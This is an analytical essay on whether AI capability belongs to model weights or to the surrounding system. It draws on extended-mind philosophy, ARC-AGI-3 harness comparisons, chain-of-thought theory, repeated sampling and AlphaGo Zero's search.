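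Opponents of hybrids often cite *The bitter lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods using large amounts of computation for search and learning keep beating systems with human insights built in. In 2025 he told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. Marc Brooker (2025) argues on his blog that Sutton's warning doesn't apply to code execution, because an interpreter doesn't encode anyone's theory of how to think and programmers have used such tools for discovery for decades. The word "neurosymbolic" covers both a model with a Python interpreter, which is compatible with Sutton's lesson if Brooker is right, and a harness with a hand-written strategy for each kind of task, which is a clearer case of what Sutton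 opposes.

### Ships, notebooks and memory files

The philosophical argument for the system view was first made about people. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navigation team on a US Navy ship works out the ship's position near land. Sailors take bearings on landmarks, a colleague records them, and another draws them as lines on a chart that cross at the ship's position. No single sailor does the whole calculation, so Hutchins attributed it to the team and its instruments. The ICML position paper bases its argument on this approach, known as distributed cognition.

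Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, apply a similar idea to individuals. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that when a part of the world does something that would count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

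Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street, so the two hold different beliefs and walk to different places.

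A harness with a memory file can produce the same situation. If two copies of the same weights get the earlier bug report, and only one has a file noting that an empty list should return "no value", that copy's first edit is likely to be right, while the other needs a failed test to find out. On the extended-mind account, the knowledge belongs to the weights and the file together. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the same connection and describes a case where the system gained a skill, not just a fact. Language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but adding steps for explicit reasoning and verification led to reasonable play.

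Clark and Chalmers also discuss a rival picture, the Naked Mind, that closely resembles the weights view. It treats the mind as a package of abilities that a person can take anywhere, with everything else an optional extra. They grant that this package is interesting in its own right, but reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. An engineer who always carries a slide rule can count on it much as he counts on his memory. This reply works better for products than for weights. A customer-service assistant may always run with the same files, but its weights may be running in thousands of other harnesses at the same moment, so no single set of files is reliably available to them.

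### Coupled to a thinker or part of one

The best-known objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this reasoning the coupling-constitution fallacy, because one thing can interact closely with another without being part of it. For example, the nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. To show that a notebook is part of someone's thinking, they say, one needs a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive.

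Clark replies with a parallel question, asking why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral pattern. The neuron didn't think, but it is part of a system that sees. Likewise, no one has to claim that the pencil or the notebook thinks. The right kind of coupling makes an object part of a larger system, and that system does the thinking. Clark adds that even a neuron belongs to one thinker rather than another because of how it connects to the rest of the system.

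In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) use the mathematics of interacting systems to defend the extended mind. They simulate two simple agents that affect each other through sound, and argue that critics underestimate how nonlinear interaction can make the parts into one system. This is close to the argument from causes and has a similar limit. Nobody would call two pendulum clocks on the same wall a thinking system, even though they can also pull each other into step and together form one physical system.

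Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, singles out Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A thinker and a notebook may form one system even if all the thinking happens in the thinker. The distinction matters for AI because the system view of capability needs only the weaker claim, that the parts form one system. Someone can hold that GPT-5.5 Pro as a whole answers 57.2% of the questions without holding that its tools think, just as a ship's crew can use a chart to fix a position even though the chart doesn't understand anything.

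Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive doesn't clearly favour the weights either. It requires processes that involve "non-derived" content, which, unlike the meaning of a stop sign, doesn't depend on social convention. Philosophers dispute whether anything inside a language model has such content. Another of their arguments applies better to AI. They argue that brains may follow a limited set of principles, but tools can work in any way at all, so no science could cover every combination of brain and tool. Harnesses vary just as freely, which is a good reason to study weights as a subject of their own, but a particular combination can still have abilities that its weights lack.

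### Where the system stops

Critics ask why, if the harness counts, the user who wrote the request, the websites the model searches and the power station don't count too, since the model also needs them. Clark and Chalmers' test is whether something would count as thinking if it happened inside the head, which rules out the power station. The brain needs a blood supply, but nobody counts the heart as part of someone's memory. A power cut stops every task, whereas a change to a memory file alters a particular answer.

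Whether a website counts as part of the system is harder to decide. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he endorsed the information when he wrote it down. They are unsure that the last is necessary, and think the internet would usually fail several of these conditions. By this standard, instructions that the harness adds to every call are good candidates for being part of the system, but a page from a single web search is not a good candidate.

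The requirement of automatic acceptance doesn't fit a person who uses an AI assistant well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies uncritical acceptance as the main way such teams fail. The paper prefers the term "AI extender", from work by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require automatic acceptance. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, hold instead that thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. This is a demanding test, and it is hard to say how a set of weights and a control loop could pass it.

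Capability claims can avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require identifying a mind. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, proposes that anyone who attributes a capacity should name its bearer, the time, the family of tasks, the permitted inputs and the available resources. If a user corrects the agent at every step, whoever makes the claim must specify whether that user is part of the bearer or one of the resources. Wu explains that the inputs matter because two systems with the same map and route-finding program will answer every question about that map identically, but when both receive reports about new surroundings, one may be able to build a new map while the other keeps using the old one. Likewise, a harness that supplies a good strategy gives the system the ability to use it, but the system's success with that strategy is not evidence that it could have found the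 strategy itself.

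## What the harness keeps of the model's own work

A harness can raise a score just by changing how much of the model's earlier output goes back into the context for the next call. This adds no facts, tools, strategy or advice, and it is a good test of the weights view because everything it restores came from the weights. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI and ARC Prize have each run the same weights in two harnesses that differ mainly in how much earlier output they keep.

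### The games and the score

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The game doesn't explain what any of these controls do. After each move it returns a new picture, or a few pictures if something is animated, and waits for as long as the player likes. Language models receive the pictures as text.

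*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, sets out design rules meant to stop prior knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and each must differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who has forgotten what they learned on level 2 will struggle on level 5.

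There are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private for ARC Prize's competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people finished.

The score depends on the number of moves, and thinking between moves costs nothing. For each level, let b be the human baseline, which is the upper-median number of moves among the people who completed it (the third-best result out of four or five), and let a be the number of moves the AI took. The level score is

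min(1.15, (b/a)²),

and an unfinished level scores zero. This is the form in ARC Prize's official scoring program, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness for these games. The formula printed in ARC Prize's own paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow level scores of up to 132%, although the text beside it gives 115% as the maximum.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. A game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

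In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. An AI that forgets can therefore lose points both by leaving levels unfinished and by wasting moves on the levels it finishes. ARC Prize also stops an attempt at a level after five times the human number of moves, but finishing that slowly would earn only 4% of the level's points.

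### What the Standard harness discards

The Standard harness is a short loop that sends the model the current picture and a record of earlier pictures and replies, carries out the action at the end of the new reply, and repeats. The model has no tools. In April 2026 the prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could leave itself notes by writing them next to its action. Around the start of June, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite such notes explicitly, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

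Notes matter because the harness drops almost everything else the model has worked out. Current models reason privately at length before each visible reply. When the Standard harness ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it discarded that reasoning after every move and removed the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 pictures. The sixth level of a public game called vc33 takes about 50 moves, so its opening moves would be gone before the end.

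In cd82, another public game, the player has to reproduce a target picture, using one key to turn a container and another to dip it in paint. Suppose that on the sixth move the model works out the right plan in its private reasoning, which is to turn the container to match the target and then dip it, but its visible reply contains only the name of a key. On the seventh move, the context includes the key it chose and the result, but not the plan. The model must work out a plan again from the pictures, and may arrive at a different one.

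### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that prevent these losses. With retained reasoning, the harness sends the next picture together with an identifier for the model's previous response. OpenAI's software uses the identifier to put the model's earlier private reasoning back into the context, ahead of the new picture. In cd82, the seventh call would then include the plan from the sixth, so the model could check that plan against the result instead of starting again. The tester never sees the text of the reasoning, so ARC Prize calls it "opaque".

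With compaction, when the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which leaves plenty of free space in the context window. The Standard harness drops old messages as new ones arrive, so the window stays nearly full, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. A rule the model discovers on the fifth move can stay in the summary for the whole game, but under the Standard harness it is lost when the message containing it drops out, unless the model has copied it into a later note.

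Summaries lose information too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the later model, says that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed. It also describes an experimental alternative in Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows.

OpenAI says it trains its models with both features: their reasoning stays in the conversation, and a summary replaces the conversation when it becomes too long. This may explain why the settings help so much. During training, a model loses nothing by keeping its conclusions in private reasoning and giving short replies. The Standard harness discards that reasoning, and the conclusions are lost with it. A model trained without retained reasoning would have had to put its conclusions in its replies to succeed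 at long tasks. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's experiment didn't test it, because it varied only the harness and not the models' training.

In that experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings on. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

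It also produced about a sixth as many output tokens. In a hypothetical game of 100 moves, a model that spends 3,000 tokens per move working out the rules again would write 300,000 tokens. If it worked out the rules once and then needed 475 tokens for each later move, it would write about 50,000. OpenAI turned on both settings for the 38.3% score, so that figure doesn't show how much each one contributed.

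Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The April paper describes the public games as easier, but in its *Official Testing Policy* ARC Prize calls them harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private set. Sol's two scores are consistent with the paper. Either way, the 38.3% is not directly comparable with a semi-private score.

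### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. It calls the harness with retained reasoning and compaction the Provider Adapter. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
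| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each evaluation once, so small differences within a column, such as 98.6% against 99.9%, mean little. The differences between the harnesses are far larger and appear at all six settings. Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

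If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to retain in the bottom row, and most of the 61.5 points there probably came from compaction. In the Standard harness, Astra does twice as well with no effort as with low effort, which is odd if more reasoning helps. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't explain the difference, and some of it could be chance because each setting was run only once.

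The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, a game cost about $315 on average, compared with $475 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Among the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses, adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens. Since this comparison excludes games that Astra failed, long failed runs in the Standard harness don't explain the savings.

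The number of moves also fell. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took about half as many moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to solve the games. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have the rules of a game.

### Whether the forgetting belongs to the test or the model

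OpenAI concluded that much of Sol's confusion "was not inherent to the model itself" and came from the harness. This is the weights view, and the case for it is unusually strong here because the two settings contain no information about the games and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The harness that discards the reasoning is like the badly lit room in Harding and Sharadin's vase example.

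Some of ARC Prize's own observations fit this account. In May 2026 it studied 160 replays and reasoning traces of two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to the idea that it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. A player who had to guess again on every move what kind of game it was would behave in much the same way.

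Better memory would probably not prevent other failures in the analysis, because a harness that preserves the model's reasoning also preserves its errors. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but on the second it led the model to plan to click on every target, and the run never recovered.

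ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information a player needs and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can, and just as efficiently, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what is worth remembering is arguably part of learning an unfamiliar task. A shared minimal interface also lets people compare companies' models without comparing their memory features too.

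Astra's improvement supports this defence. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games where Sol had scored 7.8%, so the newer weights perform far better under the same restrictions. Astra's notes, written in a compact shorthand it invented for each game, help explain the improvement. They included entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms, and "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. Writing notes good enough to continue from is a skill, and the Standard score measures it together with the skill of solving the games.

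A low Standard score can't show whether a model is bad at taking notes or doesn't take them. The April prompt said that models' replies would carry over, but not that their private reasoning would be lost. Sol's 7.8% dates from July, after ARC Prize had begun to invite notes explicitly, so an invitation alone was evidently not enough. An explicit warning, or a little training in the Standard harness, might have led to better notes. A large improvement from either would suggest that Sol lacked the habit of taking notes rather than the ability.

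Proponents of the system view can also answer OpenAI that neither harness tests a model without outside memory, since weights keep nothing between calls. The Standard harness stores notes and recent pictures, and the adapter stores reasoning and summaries. A system needs some memory like this to learn a game over 200 moves, and what the memory keeps affects how well the system learns. On their view, the 98.6% is due to both Astra's weights and the adapter's memory, even though that memory holds only the game's pictures and material derived from the model's own output.

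### A person without memory between moves

ARC Prize's policy is to try to use the same testing procedure for people and AI, so that neither has extra information or context. Its human testers had no scratch pad and got one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. But they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and the human baseline depends on that memory.

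A human tester playing under the Standard harness would forget, before every move, everything she had thought since the game began. She would see a stack of recent screens and whatever she had written beside her earlier moves. If she had written "this key turns the bucket, so match the target and then dip", she could carry on almost as before, but if she had written down only the moves, she would have to work out the game again. Most first-time testers would probably do much worse than the baseline, although someone like Otto, who has relied on a notebook for years, might do quite well. The first-time testers' poor results would be weak evidence of how well they could learn the game with their memories intact.

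The adapter is the fairer of the two harnesses for comparisons with human scores because it lets the model continue a line of thought between moves, as human memory does for people. The match is inexact because the adapter returns retained reasoning word for word, which no person can do, and both harnesses keep exact copies of recent screens. The Standard harness is a narrower test of how well a model can play when only its notes and a limited record of the game are kept.

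ARC Prize has changed its position somewhat and now treats these as separate questions, reporting a score for each. The April paper said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning anything beyond the shared minimal interface. After OpenAI published its test, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His rule still excludes hand-built game strategies, because they add the designer's own intelligence to the score.

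In effect, Chollet's rule defines the class H of allowed harnesses by what a feature was made for and who can use it. The boundary is likely to keep moving. The April paper predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside companies' products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1. Once a provider applies a memory feature to every call, customers cannot test the model without it.

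### Scores from different harnesses in one table

OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming the harness. It published its results on 29 July 2026, five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, and ended by recommending that developers use its newer programming interface, which offers both settings. ARC Prize's later runs with Astra make the general finding more credible, because ARC Prize owns the benchmark and used unpublished games, but they don't confirm the size of the gain for Sol.

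Such figures quickly get mixed up. The Decoder's headline compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first is a public-set score in OpenAI's harness and the second is a semi-private score in ARC Prize's. ARC Prize also says in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, high.

OpenAI made a similar comparison five weeks after its July test. The launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists the new model at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. OpenAI had blamed Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, but it used that score as the baseline for Sol's successor.

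The Next Web later criticised news coverage that repeated the comparison without mentioning the harnesses, and admitted that its own launch story had done the same. It said the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which it still called an enormous rise. It also reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score at maximum effort, 98.6%, while the published page gave the slightly higher score at high effort.

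Some writers reported the figures carefully from the start. Buntz (2026) put the Standard score first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the 99.9% depended on the adapter. However, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column with no harness labels, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label them. There is no matching pair of scores to show how much better Astra is than Sol when both use the adapter, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from the semi-private ones.

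## Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search

A harness can also raise a score by using more computation, without changing the weights. It can let the model write at length before answering, ask it the same question hundreds of times and keep one answer, or explore many lines of play and follow the promising ones. These methods differ greatly in how much of their success comes from capability already in the weights.

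### One pass and many

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, around a hundred in some large models. Each pass goes through the layers once, and a layer can use only the results of the layers before it. Each layer does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps a pass can do in sequence, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Some tasks seem to require many steps done in order. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101, the sequence runs 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. When the divisor is a very large number whose factors are unknown, nobody has found a way to reach the thousandth term much faster than by computing the 999 before it. A network that has to output that term without writing down earlier ones doesn't have enough layers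 to do all the squarings. If it can write the terms down, it only has to square the last one and take the remainder to get the next. The weights contain the rule for squaring, and the harness provides the loop that adds each token to the context and runs the network again.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on repeated squaring, combining long sequences of permutations and evaluating logic circuits. The networks succeeded once their depth passed a low threshold if they wrote out intermediate steps, but otherwise they needed very many layers or failed altogether. A fourth task, modular addition, is easy to split into parts. On this task, one layer was enough to tell whether a string had an odd or even number of ones. This result is compatible with the limit on that task mentioned earlier, because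 the limit applies when the strings grow longer while the precision of the network's arithmetic stays fixed.

Models improve even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong reasoning, or when the prompt merely adds "let's think step by step", a technique from 2022. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that written steps help only by cueing the model to use a good method.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. In the table, n is the length of the input.

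| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

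The general result behind the table is that a suitable transformer with t written steps can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's computation in roughly t² + n² steps. The first direction assumes a slightly idealised network, and the claim that written steps let transformers solve problems outside TC⁰ depends on standard but unproved conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, still places essentially all known results for networks without written steps inside TC⁰.

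However large the budget of reasoning steps, some problems need a larger one. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, with r(n) at least n, and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved in about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in about r(n). Earlier results established a gap only between t and t⁹ steps. Le and colleagues narrowed it by padding the inputs with blank symbols. If a slightly larger budget made no new problems solvable, the same would follow, by padding, for a still larger one, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the earlier results.

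Whether a set of weights can do a task therefore depends on the token budget. If a problem needs n³ steps on a Turing machine, no fixed weights can solve it in general with about n written steps, so a failure under that budget is not evidence against the weights. This is another reason to include a budget in the definition of H, the class of allowed harnesses.

These theorems are about what a model could do with suitable weights. A trained model may never have learned the rule it needs, or may apply it unreliably. If it gets each squaring right 99% of the time, it completes a chain of 100 squarings correctly 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 almost never. Longer reasoning allows more sequential work but also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

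Early tests of reasoning models showed that a score can be misleading when it is reported without the computing time used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in September 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 21% on the public puzzles of the original ARC-AGI benchmark, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Claude. ARC Prize concluded that there is no objective way to report a single score when computing time can vary.

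Written reasoning is still good evidence for the weights view, because the loop is the same for every task and each token of the reasoning comes from the weights.

### Many attempts at one question

A harness can also spend computation side by side, by asking the same question many times. Because it usually picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the answers differ. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

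1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, coverage is 63% with 100 attempts and 99.996% with 1,000.

For a whole test, coverage is the average of this quantity over the problems, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* The average p alone is not enough to calculate coverage. Suppose a test has two problems, one with p = 0.02 and one with p = 0. The average p is again 0.01, but a thousand attempts at each problem bring coverage to 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

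Real tests look more like this second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If every issue had had the same p of 15.9%, fewer than 30 attempts would have brought coverage to 99%. Instead, all 250 attempts failed on 44% of the issues. Across several tasks and models, coverage kept rising as k grew by four orders of magnitude, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in k.

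Wang and colleagues define capability in terms of p. They count a problem as out of reach if p is below about 0.023, roughly the highest value compatible with 128 failures in a row. They count it as solvable if p is at least 0.125, an average of one success in eight attempts. These cut-offs are sensible, but they depend on how many attempts are allowed. In one of their examples, a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, far below the lower cut-off. Yet 2,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of including a correct solution.

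A harness that can check each step before going on needs far fewer attempts. Getting one step right takes about 3.3 attempts on average, so all five take about 17, compared with about 410 attempts at the whole chain. This is the basic advantage of search over plain repetition, but it requires a way to tell good steps from bad ones.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a right answer, which is little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. If they pick one of the k answers at random, the probability that it is right is p, the same as for a single attempt, however large k is. Any gain from sampling therefore depends on a selector, and the accuracy of a selector that only chooses among the answers can't exceed coverage.

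In programming and formal proof, software can often check answers automatically, and Brown and colleagues find that gains in coverage there translate directly into better performance. Elsewhere the checker makes mistakes, and mistakes matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose p = 0.01 and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

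p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being right and a checker accepts every right answer. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 91% if the checker also accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, 50% if it accepts 1% of them, and 9% if it accepts 10%. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this share, since accepted right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion. A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when only 1% of samples are right.

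Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, shows how much a selector can do on its own. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one of which is "57", a single guess at 23 + 34 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, but a million guesses have a 99.995% chance of including the right token. If a checker that can add selects from those guesses, the combined system will get almost every two-digit sum right, as long as each sum is a single token, even though the checker does all the arithmetic.

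The pair also passes Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" if the evaluator applies it to the final output, because the accepted answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording. To reach the right verdict, the evaluator has to look at the guesses before selection. Harding and Sharadin count a change of sampling procedure as better elicitation, so their account needs a rule that excludes this kind of selector.

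Random guessing stops working as answers get longer. UNIFORM would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts to produce one particular program of 100 tokens, and accepting a vast number of alternative programs would barely reduce that number. If a system finds working programs within a few thousand attempts, and its checker gives no hints, the weights must have narrowed the possibilities enormously.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

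DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, provides one of the clearest measurements of the effect of search on fixed weights. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search repeatedly follows lines of moves from the current position, preferring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into its estimate for every move that led there. After searching, the program favours the move it has explored most.

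In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the trained network in a tournament both with and without search. Without search, the network always played its most probable move and had a rating of 3,055 Elo. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games, so a 2,130-point lead implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

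The bare network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. But it was well below the 3,739 of AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The weights alone were enough for strong play, and adding search raised it far beyond any human's. However, search achieves little by itself. When training began, the weights were random, and the program played completely at random even though it was already searching.

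The credit is harder to divide because search was also used to train the network. Searching a position produced better move probabilities than the network's initial estimates, and training adjusted the network towards them. Training also adjusted the network's forecasts of game results towards the actual results. The next round of search then started from better estimates. The bare network's 3,055 points therefore already include what search found in millions of earlier games. A gain measured by changing only the run-time harness, with the weights fixed, leaves out this contribution.

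The search also had the exact rules of Go, so it could compute the position after each move without error. DeepMind's later program MuZero planned with a learned model of the game, so its weights also held part of the information that the rules had supplied.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

A well-known early case with language models used the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles when ARC Prize prompted it directly. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reaching 50% with the same model.

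His harness gave GPT-4o each grid as an image and in several text formats, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning. The prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the hidden rule. The harness ran them on the example pairs, chose the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their outputs and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. Finally, it selected three answers to submit by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

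| Set-up | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with simple text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, which also marks differences between grids | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus repairs | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of samples added about three points. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt would have needed 43,000 samples to reach 37%, and that the best prompt would have needed 100,000 to reach 50% without repairs. Better prompts and repairs made each attempt more likely to succeed, so reaching those scores took far fewer samples. He tested only 100 puzzles, so the standard error is five points, too large to conclude much from the smaller steps in the table.

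The checker is fair here because the example pairs are part of the puzzle and a human solver sees them too. It can still accept a program that fits three examples but has the wrong rule.

Chollet had argued that language models do badly on these puzzles because they don't put together new programs while solving them. Greenblatt replied that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would never work. GPT-4o has to be fairly likely to write the right program, he argued, so it must be learning something about each new puzzle from the examples in its prompt. He added that this learning was weak, since he needed thousands of samples. He also blamed some failures on GPT-4o's poor vision, as it could not read the colours of cells in images larger than about 12 by 12.

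Chollet credits the combination of model and search. When he released the puzzles, he suggested that a deep-learning model could guide a search through possible programs. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on his competition, discusses Greenblatt's method as an example of this approach. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, and the model steers the search to the right region. Like Marcus, Chollet calls a language model with a code interpreter neurosymbolic. He accepts that the method needs a good model.

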